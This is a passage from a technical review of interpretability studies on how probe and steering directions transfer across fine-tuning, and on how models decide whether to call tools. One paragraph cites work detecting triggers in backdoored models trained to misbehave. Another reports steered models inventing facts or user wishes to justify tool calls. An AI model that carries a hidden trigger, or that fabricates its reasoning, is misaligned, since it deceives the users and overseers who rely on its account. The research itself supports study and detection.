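| Calls at a fixed projection on the old direction | As before | More than before | Do not depend on the projection |
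| Subtracting the old direction in the fine-tuned model | Fewer calls | Fewer calls | No change |
| Adding the tuned direction to the starting model | More calls | More calls, unless the starting model had the signal but ignored it | No change |
| Fine-tuned states in the starting model's later layers | More calls | No change | No change |
| Starting model's states in the fine-tuned model's later layers | Fewer calls | No change | Fewer calls |

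## Probes carried from one model to another

Any further training moves a model's hidden states, so a tool-call direction will probably change somewhat even if the training has nothing to do with tools. To judge such a change, we need to know how far training moves the directions for ordinary concepts, such as whether a request is harmful or a statement is true.

### A harm probe on eight successors

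Tsatsos trained probes on four base models and applied them, unchanged, to two successors of each. One is the developer's own instruction-tuned chat model. The other is a reasoning model that DeepSeek made by distillation, here meaning supervised fine-tuning on 800,000 examples curated with its stronger R1 model, without reinforcement learning. Distillation changes the hidden states considerably. In a preliminary run, the average cosine similarity between the base and distilled models' states on the same prompt ranged from 0.79 to 0.96 across models.

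The probes separate harmful requests from harmless ones. XSTest, a set of 450 prompts, makes this hard to do from the words alone. For example, it matches a request about killing a person with a question about killing a Python process (a running program). Tsatsos averaged each prompt's hidden states over its last eight tokens at one layer, then fitted a logistic regression, a linear classifier, to the averages. He tested each probe on types of prompt absent from its training data.

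In this study, "rotation" means the angle between two difference-of-means directions, one from each model. Tsatsos computed each direction by subtracting the average hidden state on safe prompts from the average on unsafe ones. He used the same prompts and layer for both models, and applied the base model's scaling to both. "Rotation" here doesn't mean a rotation of the whole space, as in Procrustes alignment, or the angle between two probes' weight vectors.

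| Base model | Successor | Rotation | Base probe on base (AUROC) | Base probe on successor | Successor's own probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Distilled | 34.9° | 0.878 | 0.875 | 0.881 |
| | Instruction-tuned | 33.6° | 0.878 | 0.872 | 0.899 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Distilled | 35.1° | 0.908 | 0.897 | 0.930 |
| | Instruction-tuned | 24.2° | 0.908 | 0.925 | 0.948 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Distilled | 31.2° | 0.899 | 0.903 | 0.923 |
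| | Instruction-tuned | 17.4° | 0.899 | 0.926 | 0.951 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Distilled | 30.5° | 0.931 | 0.942 | 0.958 |
| | Instruction-tuned | 17.1° | 0.931 | 0.938 | 0.948 |

The largest loss is 0.011, although the uncertainty allows a loss of 0.045 or slightly more. The angle doesn't predict the change in AUROC. The successor's own probe still beats the transferred one in all eight cases, by 0.006 to 0.033. Fine-tuning made harmful and harmless prompts slightly easier to separate, and the old probe misses part of that gain.

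The gap is larger on prompts from the OR-Bench benchmark, which the probes were not trained on. This set has 655 toxic requests and 1,319 that sound harmful but are benign. On the instruction-tuned Llama, the transferred probe reached only about 0.69, while that model's own probe reached 0.75. On the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-14B, the figures are about 0.76 and 0.82. Converted to separation, the transferred probe's result was roughly three quarters of the own probe's in these two models. Comparing the transferred probe with its performance on the base model again makes the transfer look complete, because the score changed by between −0.015 and +0.053.

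The cut-off was also less stable than the ranking. At its default cut-off, the probe flagged 29–42% of the benign but alarming requests in the base models and 38–68% in the distilled ones. Some of the transferred signal may come from the wording of the prompts. A classifier given only the text reached 0.64 on these prompts, barely below the 0.67 of Llama's base probe on its own model. On XSTest, however, it reached 0.73, well below every probe.

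### Why the probe can survive the rotation

A probe's score depends only on the part of the hidden state that lies along its weight vector, so changes in directions orthogonal to that vector don't affect the score. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (Lee and Kondor, 2026) treats those directions as invisible to the probe.

Suppose harmful and harmless prompts differ by 3 units along one axis in the base model, and the probe reads only that axis. Fine-tuning keeps this difference and adds another of 2 units along a perpendicular axis. The difference-of-means direction has now turned by 34°, but the old probe separates the prompts as well as before. How much worse it does than a new probe depends on the noise. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1 along both axes, the best linear probe on the fine-tuned model achieves a separation of 3.6, and the old probe achieves 83% of that (the cosine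 of 34°). If the standard deviation along the new axis is 3 instead, the best probe achieves 3.07, and the old one achieves 98% of that.

In the distilled models, the transferred probes kept 88–98% of the separation on XSTest, more than the 82–86% predicted from the cosines alone. This suggests that part of the rotation was in directions that don't affect the probe's output, but the evidence comes from four models and the uncertainty is wide. The instruction-tuned models showed no consistent difference from the prediction.

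A rotation of 30–35° was normal for this training. Tsatsos measured the rotation of the 38 control directions described earlier, most of which separate arbitrary groups of prompts. In three of the four distilled models, the harm direction rotated slightly more than all the directions for arbitrary groups, and in the fourth it rotated slightly less, with margins of about 0.01 in cosine. A direction for prompt length rotated further than the harm direction in all four models.

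If control directions turn by 30° during fine-tuning, a tool-call direction that turns by 30° under comparable training would need no special explanation. If it turned by 70°, we would have reason to suspect that training had added something specific to tool calls. Milder training needs its own controls, because a 30° turn would be remarkable in a model whose other directions had barely moved.

### Facts, truth and refusal

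Probes transfer less consistently from base to chat models for other concepts. Shrivastava and Holtzman (2025), in *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models*, studied the numbers that models associate with countries, occupations, political leaders and fictional people. They gave the base versions of Gemma-2-9B, Gemma-2-2B and Yi-6B a neutral sentence that only named an entity, such as a country. They then fitted a linear probe on the hidden state at the sentence's last token to predict the model's answer to a separate question, such as what the country's life expectancy is. Finally, they applied the probe to the instruction-tuned version and correlated its predictions with that model's answers.

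On many questions, the base probe did about as well as one trained on the instruction-tuned model, and it did best on countries. It often did much worse on political leaders and fictional people. In many of these cases, the instruction-tuned model's own probe was also poor, so there was little to transfer. A low correlation is also ambiguous because the probe was trained on the base model's answers. If instruction tuning changed those answers, the probe would score badly even if the representation had not changed.

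Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, tested whether a direction found in one model carries the same information and has the same effects in another. They compared Llama-3.1-8B with two models trained from it, a Tulu-3 version with supervised fine-tuning only and the official instruction-tuned model. In each model they computed a truth direction from true and false statements, for example about which country a city is in, and tested it on a kind of statement they had left out. Over 12 comparisons on the fine-tuned models, the base model's direction scored between 2.3 percentage points lower and 3.8 points higher than the fine-tuned model's own.

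Adding a truth direction to the hidden state can also switch a model's verdict on a statement between true and false. In the fine-tuned models, the effect of the base model's direction was within 0.04 of the effect of their own directions, on a scale where 1 is a complete switch. The old direction therefore still carries information about truth after fine-tuning, and later layers still respond to it.

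Refusal gave a different result. The instruction-tuned model refused every harmless request in the test when Du and colleagues added its own refusal direction. It refused 98% of them with the supervised model's direction, but only 8% with the base model's. The base model's direction had more effect in the other two models, making the base model itself refuse 59% of harmless requests and the supervised model 85%.

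The reverse transfer, from the fine-tuned models to the base model, worked. The fine-tuned refusal direction is therefore not entirely new by the definition used here, because the base model's later layers could already respond to it. It still differs from the direction that the same procedure finds in the base model.

Du and colleagues' result seems to conflict with Tsatsos's harm probe. Both studies include Llama-3.1-8B and its instruction-tuned version, and both subtract average states on harmless requests from those on harmful ones. Tsatsos found an angle of 24° between the two models' directions, whereas Du and colleagues found a very low cosine. But Tsatsos compared the same layer and the last eight tokens in both models, while Du and colleagues tried every layer and token position and kept the direction that was most effective at changing refusals. If this search settled on different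 places in the two models, some of the angle between Du and colleagues' directions comes from the search. The results are also compatible if instruction tuning left information about harm roughly where it was and changed which direction leads to a refusal.

Likewise, a probe for whether a request needs a tool could transfer perfectly to the fine-tuned model even if fine-tuning changed the direction that makes the model call one.

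Even for facts, a probe can transfer well even if fine-tuning has added something new. Du and colleagues copied hidden states from one model's runs on true statements into a different model's runs on false ones. The base model's states almost always worked in the fine-tuned models, but the fine-tuned models' states often failed in the base model. The researchers conclude that post-training keeps the old representations of facts usable and develops new ones alongside them.

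### Carrying directions between separately trained models

Armstrong and colleagues used a learned map to carry directions between 11 models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. They tested all 110 pairs, counting Llama to Gemma and Gemma to Llama separately.

Each map was fitted to hidden states at the last token, taken partway through each network and scaled to length 1. The "general" map used 5,400 ordinary questions from nine areas, with no labels for the concept that was later transferred. The ridge penalty λ was chosen by leaving out each prompt in turn and measuring the error on it.

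The transfer experiments also tested a correctness direction and a sentiment probe, in addition to the refusal results above. The correctness direction is the average difference between a model's hidden states on correct and incorrect answers to 50 multiple-choice questions. The candidate answer with the highest projection onto this direction counts as the model's choice. Recovery is the ratio R defined earlier. On ARC, a set of science questions, Llama-3.1-8B scores 53% unaided and 69% with its own correctness direction, so a carried direction that brought it to 61% would have a recovery of 50%. Recovery is negative when the model scores lower with the carried direction than unaided.

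With the general map, recovery averaged 16% on ARC and 77% on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. Adding unlabelled question–answer pairs to the map's training data raised these figures to 88% and 98%. Adding film reviews raised the sentiment probe's accuracy from 82% to 90%, the same as the second model's own probe. Random directions sent through the general map performed near or below chance.

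These two tools only read hidden states, and a direction that predicts behavior well does not necessarily steer it well. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) compares directions ranging from a fitted probe to the difference of means, in models that can either answer a question or abstain. The best direction for steering was closer to the difference of means than the best direction for prediction was. The paper therefore tests probe transfer and steering transfer separately.

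### Why coverage predicts failure

The map's training data helps explain the ARC result. Although 600 of the 5,400 general questions came from ARC, they included no candidate answers. The map was therefore never trained on the differences between right and wrong answers, which the correctness direction represents.

Armstrong and colleagues explain such failures with a short derivation. Assume that the second model's states really are a linear function of the first's, plus noise. Break the direction into components along the perpendicular axes on which the training prompts vary. If s is the sum of squared variation along one axis, ridge regression passes on this fraction of that component, on average:

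s / (s + λ)

Where s is 99 times λ, 99% gets through, and where s equals λ, half does. The coverage score c, defined earlier, is the share of the direction's length that remains. The angle θ between the carried direction and the native one then satisfies

sin θ ≤ κ √(1 − c²)

where κ is at least 1 and depends on the pair of models. In the best case, κ = 1. The general map's average coverage of 0.88 for refusal then allows an angle of up to 28°, while the 0.995 reached with relevant prompts allows less than 6°. For a map fitted only on school mathematics problems, with a coverage of 0.46, the limit is 63°. The scores for correctness on ARC are lower, at 0.58 for the general map and 0.83 with candidate answers included.

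The score indicates whether the prompts were suitable, but not which models correspond well. For refusal transfers with the general map, the score's correlation with recovery across model pairs was −0.05, even though average recovery ranged from 12% for one receiving model to 81% for another.

Whole hidden states show the same pattern. A map fitted on one area of questions explained 48% of the variance on new prompts from that area. On the other eight areas, it did much worse than guessing the average state. One map fitted on all nine areas did nearly as well as the nine specialised maps.

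Poor coverage might also explain a failure in *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025). The paper carried steering vectors for languages from Gemma-2-9B to Gemma-2-2B. For Bulgarian and Czech, the smaller model's own vectors achieved 31% and 42% accuracy, while the carried vectors achieved 1% and 2%. Transfer was generally better for languages more common in web text. The derivation would predict this pattern if the map's training data contained little Bulgarian or Czech, but the pattern could also arise if the smaller model represents rare languages differently.

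### Correspondence and inheritance

Two models' representations correspond if a simple map turns one into the other. A fine-tuned model inherits a representation if the representation was in the starting model and remained after fine-tuning. An inherited representation normally corresponds to the original, but two models' representations can also correspond when neither model inherited anything from the other.

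Lee and Kondor prove this for an extreme case, two models that give every possible token the same score on every prompt. Let h and h* be their final hidden states, of equal width, and Λ and Λ* their output matrices. Then Λ*h* = Λh, and if the columns of Λ* are linearly independent, we can solve for the second state:

h* = (Λ*ᵀΛ*)⁻¹ Λ*ᵀΛ h

A fixed matrix therefore relates the states, whatever the architecture, starting weights or training history. Lee and Kondor also prove an approximate version for models whose outputs nearly agree. The theorem covers only the last layer, so it can't explain why maps between middle layers work, but it shows that similar behaviour alone can produce correspondence.

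The data on base models support the same conclusion. Armstrong and colleagues carried directions from four base models to their own instruction-tuned versions and to unrelated instruction-tuned models. If successful transfer through a map were a sign that the tuned model inherited the direction, transfer to a base model's own tuned version should work clearly better than transfer to an unrelated model.

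| Direction | Map's training data | Recovery in own instruction-tuned version | Recovery in other instruction-tuned models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness (ARC) | General | 44% | 24% |
| | General and relevant prompts | 80% | 88% |
| Correctness (TruthfulQA) | General | 85% | 72% |
| | General and relevant prompts | 99% | 97% |
| Sentiment | General | 90% | 81% |
| | General and relevant prompts | 101% | 93% |

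When the map is fitted on relevant prompts, a shared history makes little difference to transfer, and on ARC the unrelated models do better. Shared history seems to help more when the map has poor coverage, but the experiment had only four related pairs and one random seed. So if a tool-call direction transfers well through a good map from a starting model to its tool-trained successor, we can't tell whether their shared history is the reason, because the direction could transfer equally well between two models with no common origin.

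Direct transfer is better evidence because it uses no map that could produce the agreement. We have no particular reason to expect separately trained networks to use the same coordinates for the same concept. Two random directions would be almost perpendicular, with a cosine near 0, while rotations of 17–35° correspond to cosines of 0.96 to 0.82. The natural explanation is that the successor started from the base model's weights. Tsatsos also cites a 2024 experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues on models trained to misbehave when they encounter a trigger. Directions for detecting the trigger carried over well between models with different hidden goals if they shared a base model, but not between different base models.

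The rotation limits what we can conclude from this argument. In the distilled models, between a quarter and a third of the squared length of the harm direction lies outside the base model's direction. Direct transfer only accounts for the part that still lies along the base model's direction. The rest could be the old representation, slightly moved, or a new signal added to it, and a high AUROC is compatible with both. The control directions, which represent arbitrary distinctions, moved about as far, which makes a new signal specific to harm less likely but doesn't rule it out.

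Direct transfer also doesn't show that the later model uses the direction it inherited. Tsatsos measured whether a probe could recognise harmful prompts, not what the models did with them. For tool calls, the old direction therefore also has to pass a steering test in the fine-tuned model. The truth direction passed such a test, but the base model's refusal direction largely failed.

A stricter control for inferring inheritance from direct transfer would be to apply a probe, without a map, to a separately trained model of the same width. Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen2.5-32B both have hidden states of 5,120 numbers, so this would require no new training. If shared starting weights explain why the probes transfer, a probe moved between these two models should have an AUROC close to 0.5.

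## The decision to call a tool or answer directly

Further training left the directions for harm and truth largely usable, but it could change which direction makes a model refuse. Knowing what makes a finished model call a tool helps predict which of these patterns tool calls would follow. The experiments in this section all use released chat or reasoning models, and none repeats its measurements on the checkpoint from which tool training began. They can show that an internal state for calling a tool exists and has effects, but they can't show whether it existed before tool training.

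### Two prompts that differ by one verb

Gong and colleagues wrote pairs of prompts for Qwen3-8B that differ only in one verb. Each prompt offers a single tool, which writes a file, and asks the model to do something with a function in a named file. "Execution" prompts use verbs such as *write*, *save* or *build*, and "analysis" prompts use verbs such as *discuss*, *explore* or *review*. The researchers kept only pairs in which the model called the tool for the execution prompt and answered in text for the analysis prompt, so the verb determines the decision in every pair partly because of how they selected the pairs. They held back 200 pairs for testing.

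Copying the final token's state from an execution prompt into the paired analysis prompt at layer 24 of 36 made the model call the tool on every held-out analysis prompt. All other tokens, including the verb, kept their original states, so by that layer the final token's state is enough to determine whether the model calls the tool.

The researchers computed the tool-call vector at the same layer and token. The marker that opens a call scored an average of 25.11 on analysis prompts and 32.28 on execution prompts, a gap of 7.17. Adding the vector to analysis prompts raised the score by 7.39, a sufficiency of 7.39/7.17 = 1.03, and raised the call rate from 0% to 100%. Subtracting it from execution prompts lowered the score by 7.48, a necessity of 1.04, and lowered the call rate from 100% to 0%. A single average over hundreds of coding problems therefore works as well as the state from the matching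 prompt, so the information it carries can't depend much on the particular problem.

How well the interventions work depends on the layer. With a vector estimated two layers earlier, addition produced calls on 82% of analysis prompts, and subtraction left calls on 46% of execution prompts. Layer 24 was the earliest layer tested at which both interventions worked completely. A random vector of the same length also had its largest effect at layer 24, producing calls on 19% of analysis prompts, so a small part of the effect there does not depend on the vector's direction.

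Feed-forward blocks in layers 20 to 23 write 78% of the difference between analysis and execution prompts along the tool-call vector. In another experiment, the researchers replaced those blocks' outputs on analysis prompts with the outputs from the paired execution prompts, and the model then called a tool on 95% of the analysis prompts. When they reset one number at layer 24, the projection on the vector, to its original value and left every other change in place, the call rate fell to 0%. When they instead reset everything except the projection, the call rate was 99.5%. On these prompts the vector behaves much like the direction d in the worked example, where the projection alone determines whether the model calls.

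### How far the vector generalises

Gong and colleagues tested whether the vector, which came from coding prompts, also worked for web search, database queries and email. They used 100 new prompt pairs for each and changed only the vector's length, not its direction. In Qwen3-8B, the vector induced a tool call on every prompt the model had answered with text, and stopped the call on every prompt where the model had called a tool. Random vectors did not change whether the model called a tool.

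A harder test used conversations in progress from τ²-Bench, a benchmark for agents that talk to users over several turns. These prompts contain 5,385 to 15,690 tokens and offer 16 to 43 tools. Without any adjustment, subtracting the coding vector suppressed 36.7% of the calls that Qwen3-8B would have made, and adding it induced calls on 70.0% of the turns where the model would have written text. Random vectors suppressed 1.5% of calls and induced none. Nearly two thirds of the calls remained after the subtraction, so either this setting requires a longer vector or other directions also support a call when the prompt contains a history of earlier calls.

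The last test used verb-free requests, which are requests without an instruction to act, such as questions that begin "Is it true that". The table gives the results for all seven models, each with its own vector.

| Model | Sufficiency | Necessity | Calls suppressed, τ²-Bench | Calls induced, τ²-Bench | Calls suppressed, verb-free |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.97 | 0.71 | 61.3% | 83.0% | 100% |
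| Qwen3-8B | 1.03 | 1.04 | 36.7% | 70.0% | 93.1% |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.97 | 0.84 | 97.0% | 73.0% | 100% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.84 | 0.61 | 88.4% | 7.5% | 100% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.92 | 0.88 | 91.3% | 69.0% | 100% |
| Mistral-Small-3.2-24B | 0.90 | 0.76 | 75.0% | 92.0% | 100% |
| Granite-3.3-8B | 0.81 | 0.72 | 95.5% | 45.0% | 35.5% |

The basic result holds in every model, but it generalises unevenly. Qwen3.5-4B hardly ever starts a call in τ²-Bench when the vector is added, even though its vector comes from τ²-Bench conversations. The verb-free figures probably overstate the vector's effect in some models. At 1.5 times the normal strength, a random vector also stopped 74% of the calls in Qwen3.5-9B, and there was no random control at normal strength.

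### A default that some requests suppress

The tool-call vector is a difference between two states, so it looks the same whether *write* makes a call more likely or *discuss* makes one less likely. To tell these apart, Gong and colleagues measured how likely a call is without either effect. They removed parts of the text before the request and compared neutral verbs with analysis verbs.

| Text before the request | Call probability, neutral verb | Call probability, analysis verb |
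|---|---|---|
| Format template only | 1.00 | 0.995 |
| Role instructions and format template | 0.95 | 0.41 |
| Same, plus unrelated text as long as the tool list | 0.73 | 0.16 |
| Role instructions, tool list and format template | 0.85 | 0.004 |

The format template shows what a call should look like. When it is the only text before the request, the model opens a call almost every time, even though no tool is available and the user may only have asked for a discussion. Adding the tool list makes the decision depend on the request, although some of that effect comes from having more text in the prompt, as the third row shows. This default also depends on the message containing a task. Empty messages, greetings and unrelated questions got no calls, even with the full prompt.

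The researchers then looked for the source of the difference inside the model. They used transcoders, relatives of the sparse autoencoder that approximate a feed-forward block's output as a sum of features. Each feature has an activation a, which varies with the prompt, and a fixed vector w that it writes into the hidden state. Its contribution to the gap between the two kinds of prompt is

κ = (average a on execution prompts − average a on analysis prompts) × (w·μ̂)

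where μ̂ is the tool-call vector scaled to length 1. A feature can widen the gap by being more active on execution prompts and writing towards a call, or by being more active on analysis prompts and writing away from one. Over layers 20 to 23, features that were more active on analysis prompts had a total contribution of 9.54, ignoring signs, against 4.79 for the others. In layer 23 alone the ratio was above 4. One of the features in that layer is most active on *discuss* and *explore* and writes towards words such as "none" and "nothing".

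To test whether these features restrain calls, the researchers switched off five of the strongest, out of 655,360. The call rate on analysis prompts rose from 3.0% to 25.5%. When they instead switched off five random suppressing features from the same layers, the rate was 2.5%. The five strong features therefore do restrain calls, but the model still answered most analysis prompts with text when they were off, so much of the suppression must come from elsewhere.

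Features that are more active on analysis prompts also dominate in the other six models, by factors of 1.3 to 3.3. Gong and colleagues conclude that the prompt creates a tendency to call a tool, which execution verbs mostly leave unchanged and analysis verbs suppress.

How well "default" describes this depends on which prompts count as neutral. The neutral verbs include *handle*, *process* and *use*, which could be read as mild requests to act. In a separate test, they led to calls on 87% of prompts, while the task text alone led to calls on 32%. Measured from 87%, execution verbs add few calls and analysis verbs remove nearly all of them. Measured from 32%, execution verbs add 68 points and analysis verbs remove 32. The feature totals are consistent with the researchers' conclusion, but features that are more active on execution prompts still account for a third of the contribution.

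The suppression depends on whether the available tool fits the request, not on particular words. *Review* led to a call on 4% of prompts when the tool wrote files and on 100% when it submitted reviews. *Write* led to a call on 100% of prompts with the file-writing tool and 34% with the review tool.

### Needing a tool and calling one

A tool can fit a request even when the model could answer correctly without it, as a calculator does for an easy sum. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* counts a task as needing a tool if the model fails when it has to answer without one. Its 18 simulated environments range from arithmetic to obscure facts and tracing the steps of a program. The AUROC of 0.89 to 0.96 reported earlier comes from a linear classifier fitted on 900 tasks, using the last input token's states from all layers together. Within a single level of difficulty, the AUROC was still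 0.83 to 0.96, so the classifier detects more than whether a task comes from the easy or the hard set.

The models' actual tool calls followed need much less closely. Llama-3.3-70B made 1,482 calls on 750 easy tasks. When the researchers asked Llama-3.1-8B to reason first about whether it needed a tool, its accuracy fell from 79.5% to 31.2%, because it described calls without making them. The researchers got better results by using the probe to choose the opening sentence of the model's answer, either that the model could solve the task directly or that it needed a tool. This cut calls by 38% on average and lowered accuracy by 1.7%. The hidden state therefore contained information good enough to act on, but the models used it poorly without the probe.

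*Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* defines need more strictly. A model attempts each question ten times without tools, and it counts as needing a tool for that question if it fails even once. The call rates below are calculated from the paper's counts for 4,000 arithmetic problems with a calculator and 817 factual questions with a search tool.

| Model | Arithmetic: calls when needed | Arithmetic: calls when not needed | Facts: calls when needed | Facts: calls when not needed |
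|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 76% | 45% | 32% | 18% |
| Qwen3-4B | 30% | 15% | 40% | 34% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 26% | 14% | 43% | 21% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 25% | 31% | 26% | 17% |

These models call tools only occasionally, so a developer might want to train them further. In most cases they call somewhat more often when they need the tool, but Llama-3.2-3B uses the calculator less often on the problems it gets wrong.

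The paper attributes most of this to a failure to turn knowledge into action. One piece of evidence is that forcing two of the models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to follow the need probe made their calls match their needs more often. On arithmetic, Qwen3-8B's share of mismatches fell from 42% to 9%, but it needs the calculator on only 14% of these problems, so never calling it would have brought mismatches down to about 14%. Llama-3.1-8B gives better evidence, since its mismatches on arithmetic fell from 38% to 15%, whereas never calling would have left them at about 41%. But "knowledge" here means only that a classifier can recover the label. Longer sums are harder, so a probe may respond to their length without the model having any estimate of its own ability.

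The other evidence is that the directions for need and action are nearly perpendicular at the last token in late layers. In the last layer of Llama-3.1-70B, their cosine was −0.018 on arithmetic and 0.026 on factual questions. The paper doesn't report the cosine between two probes trained for the same label on separate questions, which would show how much of this separation is due to estimation error. However, the two Qwen models had clearly higher cosines on arithmetic at some earlier positions, so the method can detect alignment.

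If a model represents needing a tool and calling one along different directions, it can fail to make a needed call even though the direction for calling is available. To test this, the researchers took questions on which the model needed a tool but hadn't called one, and pushed its internal state along the action direction, the one for calling. On arithmetic, this produced a call every time in both Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. On factual questions, it produced a call in 66% of cases for Qwen and 98% for Llama. So in a model that already calls tools occasionally, an existing direction can supply most of the missing calls. The evidence would be stronger if the researchers had included a random control and stated which layer they used, since almost any model can be pushed into a call this way near the output.

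A third sense of "needed" comes from the correct next step in a dataset of recorded agent work. Tatsat and Shater (2026), in *Beyond the Black Box*, use these steps as labels to train a probe on sparse autoencoder features from GPT-OSS 20B and Gemma 3 27B. The labels don't depend on what the model can do alone or what it is about to do. They also remove the most important features and check whether the probe's answer changes, which tests the probe but not the model's own decision.

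### Decisions before the visible reasoning

Qwen3-8B made its decision at the first output token because Gong and colleagues had turned off its reasoning mode. Reasoning models first write a long passage in which they appear to weigh whether to call a tool. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) fitted probes at several points in this passage for Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B on two benchmarks. Before the first word of reasoning, the best probes predicted the eventual decision with an AUROC above 0.90 in all four combinations of model and benchmark, and above 0.95 in three. The AUROC dipped early, about 5% of the way through the reasoning, and was close to 1 by the end. In more than 80% of cases, the probe's prediction was the same before and after the reasoning.

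Some of this success may come from the prompts. In one benchmark the list of tools can be empty, and the other includes requests that none of the tools can serve. A probe can predict "no call" on such prompts from information in the prompt, even if the model hasn't yet decided whether to call a tool.

The steering results are better evidence that the state affects the decision. Esakkiraja and colleagues averaged the states before the reasoning, separately for prompts with and without a call, and took the difference between the two averages. On the first benchmark, adding this vector to Qwen3-4B turned 62% of text answers into calls, and subtracting it turned 49% of calls into text. The corresponding figures for GLM-Z1-9B were 21% and 11% on that benchmark, and 79% and 58% on the second, where the steering was stronger. A vector for an unrelated true/false distinction changed no decisions.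 However, the researchers kept adding the vector while the model wrote its reasoning, so the experiment can't show that changing the state before the first word would have been enough to change the decision.

Under steering, the reasoning often changed to support the new decision. In one example, a user asks for the song "Baby Shark", and the only tool sets the volume. Unsteered, Qwen3-4B writes that it can't play music. With the vector added, it writes that the user must want the volume set, and sets it to 100. Two language models judged such changes. They agreed on 58 of Qwen3-4B's new calls, and attributed 53 of those to invented facts or invented user wishes. If fine-tuning made a model call tools more often, the model's written reasoning would therefore be a poor guide to what had changed inside it.

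When a fine-tuned model and its starting model reason before deciding whether to call a tool, they will write different passages, and that alone will make their internal states differ at the end. Comparing their states at the last token of the prompt avoids this problem, as does feeding both models the same passage.

### One direction for all tools, or several

A model may have one direction for calling in general, or a separate one for each tool. This matters for training on a new tool, because a general direction would already be there to reuse. Chen, Siu and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Tool Use with Heading-Specific Activation Steering*, computed separate vectors for running code, searching the web and asking the user a question, in five instruction-tuned models from 7 to 70 billion parameters. Their prompts ask the model to begin each step with a heading such as "Reasoning", "Code"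 or "Search". Each vector is the average state at a "Reasoning" heading minus the average state at the tool's heading, so adding it discourages that tool. On mathematics problems, it cut the number of calls per problem in Llama-3.1-8B from 1.93 to 0.35. (Like Esakkiraja and colleagues, they speak of a "base model" in their comparisons, by which both mean the same model without steering.)

The cosines between vectors for different tools ranged from 0.324 to 0.643, and code and search were always the most similar pair. Chen and colleagues also took the largest tenth of the coordinates in each tool's vector. For each pair of tools, they divided the number of coordinates in both sets by the number in either. This overlap was between 0.11 and 0.23, and they conclude that different tools mostly have distinct signatures.

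Neither measure settles the question. Two random selections of a tenth of the coordinates would have an overlap of about 0.05, so the observed values are two to four times what chance would give. For the overlap of all three tools, they report 0.04 to 0.07, more than ten times chance. That sounds like sharing, but a few coordinates with large values in every hidden state could produce it too. The cosines have a different problem, since every vector contains the "Reasoning" state. Suppose that the states for reasoning, code and search are perpendicular and equally long, so the two tools have nothing in common. Then

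cos(r − t_code, r − t_search) = ‖r‖² / (√2‖r‖ · √2‖r‖) = 0.5

A cosine around 0.5 can thus arise purely from subtracting both tools from the same thing.

Gong and colleagues avoid this by offering the same tool in both prompts of a pair, so the prompts differ only in whether the model should use it. Their vector from file-writing prompts also controlled search, database and email calls in Qwen3-8B, so that model has a shared direction for calling several tools. In Granite-3.3-8B, the same kind of transfer succeeded only 43% of the time on average. A model with a shared direction for calling tools could also have separate directions for which tool to name, like the tool vectors described earlier.

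The format of the call also matters. Chen and colleagues computed a vector from actions written under headings, and it removed 64% of Llama-3.1-8B's calls when the model had to write its actions in JSON instead. A vector computed from the JSON format removed only 16% of calls under headings. If the fine-tuning data use a new format, the direction for calling may move for that reason alone, so a comparison of the model before and after fine-tuning should control for format.

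The effect of steering also depends on how the direction is estimated. In Llama-3.1-70B, a linear probe separated "Code" from "Reasoning" headings perfectly, but steering with its direction left 1.24 tool calls per problem, compared with 0.24 for the difference of means. A researcher who compared only the probes' directions before and after fine-tuning could miss a change in the direction with the larger effect.

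### What training could change in an occasional caller

Gong and colleagues' account suggests that a model may use tools only occasionally because the prompt creates a strong tendency to call, which the model then suppresses on most requests. If so, training could raise the call rate by weakening the suppression. This is an inference, because they didn't fine-tune any model on tool calls. If the suppressing features became less active, the projection on the tool-call vector would rise and later layers would respond as before, which is reweighting. If later layers stopped responding to a low projection, that would be rewiring, and neither change requires a new direction.

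The change might not have to be large. Switching off the five features moved the projection on analysis prompts only 9% of the way to its level on execution prompts, yet the call rate rose from 3.0% to 25.5%. Swapping the feed-forward outputs lowered the projection on execution prompts about three quarters of the way to the analysis level, yet 93% of those prompts still led to a call. For many of these prompts, the level at which the model switches between answering directly and calling the tool therefore seems to be close to the analysis level.

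A model could also call rarely because it has no default tendency to open a call. Even Qwen3-8B almost never opened one without the format template. A starting model that was never trained on such a template might have no tendency to suppress, in which case fine-tuning would have to build the connection between the template and the marker. An easy way to tell the two explanations apart is to give the starting model the format template alone. If it nearly always opens a call, it already has the default tendency.

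Weaker suppression would not make a model reliable, however, because unnecessary calls would increase along with necessary ones. To call only when it needs the tool, a model that calls occasionally has to make its calls depend on something like the need signal. In most of the models above, that signal already varies a little with calling, so strengthening the connection would count as rewiring. Llama-3.2-3B on arithmetic is harder to classify because its calls don't rise with need at all. If training made them do so, the result would be close to a new representation as defined here, even though the model already had the information. Counting calls on problems the model can solve unaided would give a first indication of which change took place. These calls should become more frequent if training only weakened the suppression, and less frequent if it tied calls to need.

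## Reinforcement learning for tool calls, compared feature by feature

Gong and colleagues found features that restrain tool calls, but they studied a finished model, so their results can't show what training changed. In *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature*, Shportko, Bhokare and colleagues (2026) compared the base model Qwen2.5-3B with a model from the same family that had been trained with reinforcement learning to call tools. They used a crosscoder, which describes both models' hidden states with a single list of features, and found that amplifying one feature reserved for the trained model was enough to produce many more calls. Whether this shows that training created the feature depends partly on how a crosscoder assigns features to models.

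### How a crosscoder compares two models

Two sparse autoencoders, trained separately on two models, produce two lists of features with no guarantee that the entries correspond. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, proposed training one network on both models instead, in a note they described as preliminary. The researcher runs the starting model and the fine-tuned model on the same text and takes their hidden states, h_s and h_f, at the same token and layer. An encoder reads both states and gives each feature j a single activation f_j, which is zero for most features. Two decoders then rebuild the states:

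h_s ≈ Σ f_j u_j + c_s

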